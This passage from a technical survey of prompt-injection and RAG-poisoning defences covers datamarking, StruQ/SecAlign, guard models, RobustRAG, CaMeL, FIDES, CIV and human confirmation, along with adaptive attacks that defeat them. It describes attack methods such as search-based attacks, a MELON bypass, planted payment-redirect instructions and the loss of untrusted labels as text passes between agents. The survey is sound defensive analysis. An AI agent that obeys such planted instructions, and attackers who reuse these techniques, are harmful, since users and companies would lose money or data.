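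Datamarking had no measurable effect on performance on ordinary tasks, but encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at them. Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models and advise against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the delimiters can insert them too.

Google tried a version that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the markers work mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger the model. If so, the model hasn't really learned which text is data, and an attacker could look for wording that still triggers it when broken up.

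### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence modelled on parameterised SQL. The application submits its prompt and the data separately. A program filters out any text in the data that could be mistaken for a separator, then joins the prompt and data with reserved separator tokens. The model has had extra training with examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it.

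Unlike a SQL database, the model still reads instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, and it has only learned a tendency to ignore instructions after the separator. In the original tests, manually written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. Automated attacks on a Llama model succeeded more often. The success rate of TAP, in which a language model writes and refines the attack, fell from 97% to 9%, but that of GCG, which uses the target model's internal calculations to choose tokens, fell only to 58%.

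Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, blamed the training objective. If x is an input containing an injection and y₁ is the answer to the legitimate request, StruQ's training minimises

−log p(y₁ | x)

Training a model only on the right answer, y₁, makes that answer more probable but gives the model no example of what to avoid. SecAlign adds y₂, the answer that obeys the injection, and trains the model to prefer y₁ to y₂. After this training, manually written attacks never succeeded, and automated attacks mostly had success rates below 10%, even though the attacker had full access to the model's internals.

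Both papers report little or no loss of quality in the model's ordinary answers. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) retested the two methods on Llama 3 8B and found some loss with each.

StruQ also assumes that the attacker can't change the prompt, so it would not help against someone who could rewrite stored system prompts, as CodeWall says it could have done with Lilli's.

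### Screening text before the model reads it

A detector leaves the main model unchanged and examines the text on its way in. Many detectors are small classifiers trained on harmless and hostile examples. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, used a general-purpose language model as the guard:

1. The application sends the retrieved text to the guard and asks whether it contains an injected instruction.
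2. If it does, the guard copies out the instruction.
3. A program finds the same words in the original text, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them.
4. The main model reads what is left and carries on with the user's task.

Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo's 629 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal, using an agent running on GPT-4.1. They tried four fixed attacks and counted a success if any of them worked.

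| Guard model | Clean results flagged | Injections missed | Attack success rate | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 54.53% | 64.27% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11.24% | 15.74% | 6.84% | 51.35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.47% | 68.68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0.00% | 72.02% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.08% | 76.35% |

GPT-4.1 used as a guard detected nearly every injection, although more than half succeeded against the undefended agent running on the same model. Older detectors did much worse in this test. A Protect AI classifier flagged 28% of clean results and missed 22% of injections, and DataSentinel, a specially trained model, missed 49%.

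Shi and colleagues say PromptArmor also withstood attacks they designed to get around it, though independent tests would be stronger evidence. *PISmith* (2026) tests seven defences, including PromptArmor, against a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful attacks. The defences used Qwen3-4B, a small model, so the test doesn't establish how PromptArmor performs with stronger ones.

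### Attacks that adapt to the defence

The usual test runs a fixed set of known attacks against a new defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that this shows very little about an attacker who has studied the defence. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Two of them, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address users who try to misuse a model. The other ten address prompt injection:

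| Type | Defences attacked |
|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting; prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the retrieved text |
| Training | StruQ; Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Hidden checks | DataSentinel, MELON |

Hidden checks rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. DataSentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the retrieved text, and treats failure to repeat the key as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the retrieved text rather than the user.

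All the attacks repeated the same cycle of writing candidate texts, scoring the defended system's responses and revising the best texts. In the search attack, a language model revised the texts using the target's output and a score from a second model, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Other versions used reinforcement learning or gradients calculated inside the target model. The researchers also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

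The search attack ran on 80 AgentDojo pairs. "Fixed" means the benchmark's important-message attack, and the last column covers ordinary tasks with no attack.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
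| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

GPT-5 Mini with no added defence shows how a fixed test can mislead. The fixed attacks had a 0% success rate against it, but the search attack succeeded in three-quarters of the scenarios, taking a median of 58 queries when it did. Three of the four detectors also sharply reduced the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed. The fourth, PromptGuard, didn't, but it stopped hardly any of the fixed attacks.

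The trained models did no better. The reported success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks against Meta SecAlign was 2%, and the search attack raised it to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack beat StruQ in every case tested, often by imitating a system prompt. DataSentinel's original evaluation reported almost no missed injections, but the same kind of attack got past it every time. Against MELON, the search attack produced an instruction that told the agent to ignore it during a summarising task, so the tool call appeared only in the real run.

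Datamarking and encoding might hold up better than the spotlighting results suggest, because Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as a use of delimiters, the version that Hines and colleagues advised against. GPT-5 Mini was clearly harder to attack than the other models. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would overcome it, but they did not show this. They left out designs in which an agent plans its actions before reading untrusted text, which the next section discusses.

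Zhan, Fang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassing all eight defences they tried, with success rates above 50%. Writing such attacks may not require much expertise. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants such as Claude Code read the code of three defences, DataSentinel, MELON and DRIFT, and wrote attacks that raised success rates against them by up to 50–60%.

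Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Someone who pastes a well-known injection into a product review may well fail.

### How many attempts an attacker gets

Most individual attempts in the competition failed. With PromptGuard in place, only 1.3% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini at medium reasoning succeeded in the one scenario tested. But if each try had an independent 1.3% chance, an attacker with 100 tries would have about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.987¹⁰⁰). This is only a rough guide, because participants differed in skill and learned as they went, but it shows why a success rate should be reported with the number of attempts.

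An attacker also needs to see what went wrong. Competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the search attack on the detectors had access to the detectors' confidence scores. Someone who sends a single email to a stranger's assistant learns much less. The Open WebUI flaws are closer to the researchers' conditions, because the attacker already has an account. The attacker could upload drafts to their own knowledge base, question the same model about them, and overwrite a colleague's document only once the wording worked. These practice runs would look like ordinary use, though success would not be certain because the colleague's chat might have a different system prompt or different tools.

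How resistant a model appears to prompt injection depends heavily on which attacks are tested. In *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, Yang, Na and Choi (2026) planted instructions in web pages and asked a chatbot running on ChatGPT 5.3 to summarise the pages. A known technique worked in 4 of 136 attempts (3%), while a new one worked in 121 of 168 (72%). If they had tried only the known technique, the chatbot would have seemed resistant. The researchers, from Soongsil University in Seoul, ran the test in Korean, and the rates might differ in other languages. The injection scores that developers publish for their own models are also hard to interpret without knowing which attacks the developer ran, how many attempts it allowed and whether the attacks adapted.

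### False statements and trusted sources

Spotlighting, StruQ and SecAlign would not stop knowledge poisoning even if they worked perfectly. If an attacker changes the refund period in a shop's article from thirty days to one year, a model that treats the article as data will still output "one year" when a customer asks.

PromptArmor's guard would probably let the altered sentence through too, because the sentence answers exactly what the customer asked. Shi and colleagues list the knowledge bases of RAG applications among the places where attackers can inject text, but they define the attack as planting malicious instructions. A guard would need the true period to catch the false one, and the application retrieved the article because the model didn't have that information.

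A planted instruction can also escape screening if the application doesn't check the source it came from. Google's version of spotlighting uses the route by which data reached the model to determine which parts of an email an outsider could have written, and marks those parts. A developer who applied the same rule might leave a company's own help articles unmarked. If an API flaw lets an outsider edit one of those articles, the outsider's text reaches the model through the trusted route.

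Operators have practical reasons to exempt internal documents. A guard like PromptArmor adds at least one model call for each text it checks, and internal documents are full of legitimate instructions. A guide for support staff might include steps such as restarting the server and then emailing the customer. Hines and colleagues point out that a model can accidentally obey such text, even though it was meant for human readers. A detector may have trouble telling it from an attack, and if PromptArmor's guard made that mistake, it would delete the steps an employee was asking about.

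Developers can avoid part of this problem by marking all retrieved text as data, whatever its source. Datamarking adds little overhead, and StruQ's separate channel can hold internal articles as well as web pages. Planted instructions would then no longer be exempt, subject to the weaknesses already described, but marking would not address the refund period.

### RobustRAG: comparing answers from separate passages

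RobustRAG can resist false statements as well as instructions because it doesn't depend on recognising either. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had the model answer the question several times, each time from a different passage, then combined the answers. A bad passage can corrupt only the answer based on it.

The difficulty is in combining answers that say the same thing in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It then asks the model to answer the question again from the common keywords alone, without the passages. A keyword has to appear in at least

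min(0.2 × n, 3)

answers, where n is the number of passages that produced an answer other than "I don't know". The two numbers are the researchers' settings for short questions. A second version combines the model's probabilities for each next token, which loses less information in long answers.

With either version, Xiang and colleagues can calculate a guarantee for a given question. They work out which keywords or tokens any one bad passage could add or remove, generate every answer that could result, and check that all are correct. The guarantee holds whatever wording the attacker chooses, so it can't fail the way the defences tested by Nasr and colleagues did.

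With ten passages, one of them malicious, RobustRAG could guarantee a correct answer for only 31% to 38% of 100 questions from RealtimeQA, and for 26% to 36% from Natural Questions. In tests with actual attacks on these questions, it cut attack success rates from as high as 97% to at most 15%. Accuracy without an attack stayed close to that of ordinary RAG in most cases, but answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

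### When the attacker controls all ten passages

In the refund example, suppose ten retrieved chunks give the refund period, and an attacker changes it from thirty days to one year in some of them. Every chunk produces an answer, so n is 10 and, under the keyword rule, a keyword must appear at least twice.

| Chunks altered | Answers with "thirty days" | Answers with "one year" | Keywords the model receives |
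|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | Thirty days |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | Thirty days |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | Both |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Both |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | One year |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | One year |

If one chunk is altered, the rule discards the false period. If two are altered, the model receives both periods and might choose either. If nine are altered, the rule discards the only correct answer, and if all ten are altered, no chunk contains the correct answer. In Xiang and colleagues' measurements, the share of questions with a guarantee fell as the number of bad passages rose, and reached zero at five out of ten.

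Open WebUI's web-import flaw, which let an attacker replace a whole collection with one page, creates the situation in the last row. If ten chunks of that page repeat the false period, RobustRAG will find that they all agree. An attacker who uses the batch flaw to edit documents one at a time can get the same result by altering every relevant document.

An attacker may not need to alter that many. If only one of the ten chunks gives the refund period, the other nine produce "I don't know". Then n is 1, the threshold is 0.2, and the keyword from a single altered chunk is enough. The guarantee doesn't apply here, because it requires useful honest chunks to outnumber malicious ones. The main results also concern added chunks, which push out the lowest-ranked honest ones, whereas an attacker who can edit chunks can choose the one that matters most.

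Xiang and colleagues assume that only a few retrieved passages are malicious, citing web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control all the top-ranked sites. Later work makes a similar assumption. The default test in *PRA-RAG* (2026) poisons one of eight retrieved texts (20%, rounded down). The assumption is reasonable for the web because ten pages usually have several owners and run on different servers, so breaking into one doesn't give access to the rest. In a company's knowledge base, ten retrieved chunks may all be behind the same API, and a missing authorization check that exposes one can expose them all.

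## Limiting what retrieved text can cause

Comparing retrieved passages doesn't help when an attacker controls all of them, and a persistent attacker can often get an instruction past markers, training and filters. Other defences assume that retrieved text will sometimes fool the model, so they restrict what it can do next. The aim is that a hostile article can't add a payment to an agent's task or change where the money goes.

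### CaMeL: planning before reading

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind's paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It extends a two-model pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the work and has tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a second model that has no tools.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a weakness that the DeepMind researchers found in his pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the notes of a meeting. The reading model has to extract the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different one, and the assistant then sends the document to the attacker without departing from its plan. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each value came from:

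1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a program for it in a restricted version of Python. It never reads the retrieved text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the reading model. That model returns an answer in a set format, such as an email address.
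4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the call, its arguments and their tags. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, a policy is a Python function that allows or denies the call and gives a reason. The application can also ask the user to approve a call, for instance before it emails an unknown address.

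A planted instruction can still mislead the model that reads the retrieved text, but it can change only the value that model returns. In the Gemini calendar attack, a program written from the user's question alone would have had no line that creates an event.

### A refund article that asks for a payment

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to find out what the company's policy allows for order 4471 and refund it to the customer's card. An attacker has added a sentence to the refund article telling the assistant to send the money to a new bank account. The planning model might write this program, in which `ask_reader` calls the reading model:

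```
order = get_order("4471")
article = search_articles("refund policy")
amount = ask_reader("How much can we refund?", article, order)
pay(recipient=order.card, amount=amount)
show_user(amount)
```

The attack fails because the planning model wrote the fourth line before the application fetched the article. The recipient comes from the order, and nothing in the article can change it or add a second payment.

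The employee might instead have asked the assistant to pay the refund to whichever account the policy specifies. The program would then take the recipient from the article, and the policy check would have to stop the payment. Nikolaou and colleagues give a suitable rule, in which a "tainted" value is one that came from an untrusted source:

send_money is allowed only if neither recipient nor amount is tainted

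The interpreter would refuse the call because the account number is tainted. But under this rule it would also refuse the original program's payment, even if the article is genuine, because the amount comes from the article too. To pay refunds automatically, the company would have to trust the article or calculate the amount without it.

Now suppose the attacker only changes the compensation for a late delivery from $40 to $400, and the employee only asks how much the customer is owed, so the program contains no payment step. The reading model correctly reports that the article allows $400, and the assistant displays the figure. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL doesn't inspect what the user is shown. The paper proposes scanning answers for suspicious instructions and links, but "$400" contains neither. The employee may then pay the money by hand.

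Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that fixing the program in advance protects which actions can run and under what conditions, but not the values that pass through the program. If the program pays a refund when the article allows one, a false article can still trigger the payment. They call this branch steering and demonstrated it on agents that operate a computer screen, where a policy can do little because what a click does depends on what is on the screen.

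### FIDES: labels for integrity and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program first. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, "trusted" or "untrusted", and a secrecy label that lists who may read it.

When an agent combines data, FIDES combines the labels cautiously. A summary of a trusted document and an untrusted one is untrusted. If only A, B and C may read one document and only B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a summary of both. An integrity label can also list a document's possible writers, and the summary's label then lists the possible writers of both documents.

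The agent's context has labels as well. If the planning model reads an untrusted email, its context becomes untrusted and so do its later decisions. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables whose contents the planning model doesn't see. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool or have an isolated model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but doing so restricts what it may do afterwards. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could let the planning model act on a yes-or-no answer from the isolated model, such as whether an email requests a meeting, because one bit is too little to hold an instruction.

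FIDES then applies two main policies to tool calls. A consequential action, such as a payment, is allowed only if both the decision to take it and its arguments are trusted. Information may be sent out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The formal guarantee for secrecy covers data that the agent sends directly, but an observer might still infer secret information from the order of the agent's actions. Tallam and Miller describe a similar leak in CaMeL, where a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, so the number of visits in the page's access log reveals the secret.

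Like CaMeL, FIDES would display the false $400. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as inconsequential, but say a developer could check them too. They acknowledge that a planted instruction can make the isolated model return a wrong result, such as an empty summary. They say a stricter policy requiring trusted arguments could keep such a result out of a tool call.

### The cost in completed tasks

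Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. This table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when not under attack, and the number of injections that succeeded in a separate test. The basic agent reads every tool result directly.

| | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace tasks | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
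| Travel tasks | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking tasks | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack tasks | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Successful injections, after manual review | 152 | 0 | 0 |

Costa and colleagues say FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the basic agent, but both agents in that comparison have the same policies. If each environment has equal weight, the unprotected agent completed about 84% of tasks and FIDES about 50%. Using OpenAI's o1 model, which was better at using the variables, raised FIDES's result on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

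The benchmark counted three successful injections against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues reclassified them after inspection. Across the planners they tested, the misjudged cases included payments or other actions that a policy had blocked, messages that the policies allowed, and attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions. A false refund amount would be in the last group, so the resulting count of zero successful injections doesn't cover knowledge poisoning.

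Many of the lost tasks require the agent to decide what to do based on what it reads, such as paying a bill according to instructions in a file. FIDES blocks these tasks by design, because reading the file makes the agent's context untrusted. They make up 44% of tasks in the banking environment but only 5% in the workspace environment.

Sources agree more about CaMeL's security than about how many tasks it completes. Tallam and Miller report that it completes 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, but their citation for the figure names a different paper. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing system, adapted CaMeL's released code to the benchmark. In that test, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 tasks without an attack (30%) and 195 of 629 under attack (31%). SecureClaw completed 59 and 356, respectively. The adaptation and the choice of model may explain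 part of the gap between 67% and 30%.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons are unfair to the protected agents. An unprotected agent would normally need a person's approval before sending money, but the benchmark lets it act freely. They therefore also count how many approvals an agent needs. Their system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and tells the planning model about the labels and policies, so the model can avoid opening untrusted data unnecessarily. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than FIDES did, and it reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

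CaMeL may run most of a long program before a policy blocks the last step, which wastes the earlier work. To address this, CaMeLoT checks every path through the program before any tool runs. If it finds a violation, it gives the planning model feedback on what to repair. It can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a payment. It is deliberately cautious with loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

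Foerster and colleagues found a larger performance loss for agents that use a screen. Their version of CaMeL retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

### Labels when the API is broken

The zero result in the FIDES test depends on correct labels. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This was a sensible way to test the policies, but it meant no attack could arrive in a field marked as trusted.

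Costa and colleagues give corporate database search as an example of a tool that returns trusted data. But if a broken API endpoint lets an outsider write to the database, the outsider's text also gets the trusted label. None of these studies tests this case, so the consequences described here come from analyzing the designs.

The consequences would be worse for FIDES, which hides a result from the planning model only if the result's label is more restrictive than the context's. With a trusted label, the altered refund article would enter the planning model's context, and the model's later decisions would still count as trusted, so the policy would allow a payment to the attacker's account. CaMeL's planning model would still never read the article, so the article couldn't make it add a payment. But if the program took the account number from the article, that number would pass the check on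 tainted values.

A better label would record which account wrote the text. The application has to record this when it receives the change, because the permissions table shows only who should have been able to write. In Open WebUI's batch flaw, the server knew which account had sent the request, but the altered file presumably still showed its original owner. This table compares three ways of labelling a refund article:

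| How someone changes the article | Trust everything internal | Trust the article's owner | Record the account that made the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner edits it | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A colleague exploits a missing ownership check | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| An outsider uses an endpoint that requires no login | Wrong | Wrong | Correct, if no recorded writer means "untrusted" |
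| An intruder uses the owner's stolen password | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| An intruder rewrites the database row through SQL injection | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong, unless something outside the database protects the label |

In the second row, the label could act as a second authorization check. The write API accepts the colleague's change, but a policy that counts only the finance team as a trusted source on refunds would treat the article as untrusted. This works only if the broken endpoint still records who made the change, and a developer who forgot the authorization check may have forgotten that too. Setting the label in the database layer, with "untrusted" as the default, would reduce that risk.

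The label on an imported web page needs to record both the account that requested the import and the page's address. With only the account, the system would treat a stranger's text as if the employee who imported it had written it. The page's chunks must carry the same label, and so must anything a model writes from them.

Even a correct label doesn't settle whether the user authorized the action, which needs the separate check that Surapani and colleagues recommend.

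The closest experimental evidence comes from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which shows that text can lose its "untrusted" label when it passes between agents. The experiment used a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted. The coordinating agent then put its summary into a request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instruction. The messaging agent's planning model then added the email.

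Each agent followed its own rules, and the attack succeeded only because untrusted text came to be treated as trusted as it passed between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents and 0.0% with the separate channels. The benchmark's attacks probably seldom exploited the gap, since only 0.2% succeeded against separately protected agents. That rate is little evidence of how such agents would fare under an API flaw, which could mislabel every planted text from the start.

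### Signed documents, stored versions and rollback

An application can detect some unauthorized changes by comparing a document's hash with the hash of the approved version. The approved hash has to be stored where the attacker can't change it. Open WebUI's batch function saved a new hash with the new text, so the text would have matched the saved hash.

A digital signature avoids this problem because only someone with a secret key can produce a valid one. But if the API server signs every change it accepts, it will sign the attacker's change too. Only a separate publishing step, which runs after an authorized person has approved the text, should have access to the key. A signature then shows that someone approved the document, though not that it is true or that the approver's account was secure.

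Several details determine what signatures can catch in a retrieval system:

- The application should sign each chunk's hash and check it at retrieval, since an attacker may write straight to the vector store and leave the source document alone.
- The signature should cover a version number. Without one, an attacker could restore last year's refund policy, which has a valid signature.
- A signed list of all current documents would reveal deletions. Signatures on individual documents can't show that one is missing.

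The same method works for system prompts. A company could keep its main prompts in version control, require a second person to review changes, and have the application refuse any prompt that doesn't match the released version. If Lilli had worked this way, rewriting a prompt in the database would have caused an error instead of changing its advice. Reviewing the instructions of 384,000 assistants would be impractical, but the company could still keep earlier versions of those instructions.

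Stored versions also let the team roll back an overwrite that would otherwise be permanent, such as one made through Open WebUI's batch flaw. Rollback only works if the application's own database account can't alter the old versions. The team must also rebuild the vector store, or the false text will remain in the chunks. Records of who wrote what help the team find the false text faster, because they can list everything a stolen account changed. Rollback doesn't undo emails or payments that the false text has already caused.

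### Contextual Integrity Verification

*Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) applies signatures and trust levels inside the model. Its method, Contextual Integrity Verification (CIV), gives every token one of five trust levels, from highest to lowest: system prompt, user, tools, documents and web pages. The server signs each token, along with its level and position, using HMAC, a code that requires a secret key. Changing a token or raising its level invalidates the code, and the server stops the request.

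CIV then restricts attention, the process by which a model uses some tokens to interpret others. Gupta claims to prove that a token can't influence the model's internal state at any token with a higher trust level. If token p has trust Tₚ and token q has trust T_q, the claim is:

if Tₚ < T_q, the final state at q does not depend on p

For this to hold, q must not read p. But the rule printed in the paper blocks reading only when the reader has the lower trust level. With Gupta's example values, a system-prompt token with trust level 100 can read a web token with trust level 20, but the web token can't read the system prompt. The proof requires the reverse. The released code may apply the intended rule, but the guarantee doesn't follow from the printed rule.

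Even with the rule corrected, the theorem would not protect the answer. CIV gives each generated token the lowest trust level among the tokens before it, so an answer generated after a web page has the web page's trust level. The theorem doesn't rule out influence between tokens at the same level.

Gupta reports that none of 346 attack prompts succeeded, compared with about half against the undefended model. Without signatures, 7.1% succeeded. In ordinary use, 93.1% of output tokens matched the original model's, and responses took 9.2 seconds instead of 4.4. These are Gupta's own results, and many of the attack prompts were attempts by users to misuse the model.

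CIV also assumes that the server labels each source correctly. Its signatures detect changes made after labelling, but an API flaw lets an attacker change the text before then. The server would validly sign an altered help article as a document, and it would sign a system prompt that an attacker had rewritten in the database at the highest trust level. Gupta's threat model excludes the second case, because it limits attackers to the user's level and below. CIV doesn't address attacks within one level, so it offers no protection when the system retrieves both a false article and a genuine one for the same question.

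### Asking a person to confirm

Human confirmation can stop an action even when the labels are wrong. Kenney and colleagues recommend it for transfers, deletions, publication outside the organisation, privilege changes, bulk exports, changes to live systems and expensive calls. Tallam and Miller propose three levels. An agent could read public or open internal data after a basic check. Changes within the user's own environment that involve untrusted data would need a quick confirmation, and irreversible or external actions would need stronger approval.

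The main danger is that people stop reading approval requests. Willison warns that users who are asked constantly may start saying yes to everything. Prudentia reduces the number of requests by letting a user endorse a piece of data, such as an email listing ten tasks, instead of approving each action based on it. But endorsing the email labels all of it "trusted", including any eleventh task that an attacker has hidden in it. People may be especially quick to endorse a help article they have used for years.

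The request also has to show what the tool will do. In Miggo's attack, Gemini told the user only that Saturday was free. A confirmation screen should take the recipient and amount from the tool call itself, since the model's summary could omit or misstate either.

A person reviewing a $400 refund to the correct recipient may still approve it, because the company's own article gives that figure. The payment system can show what the customer originally paid and reject any refund above that amount. It can get the original payment from the order without reading the article.
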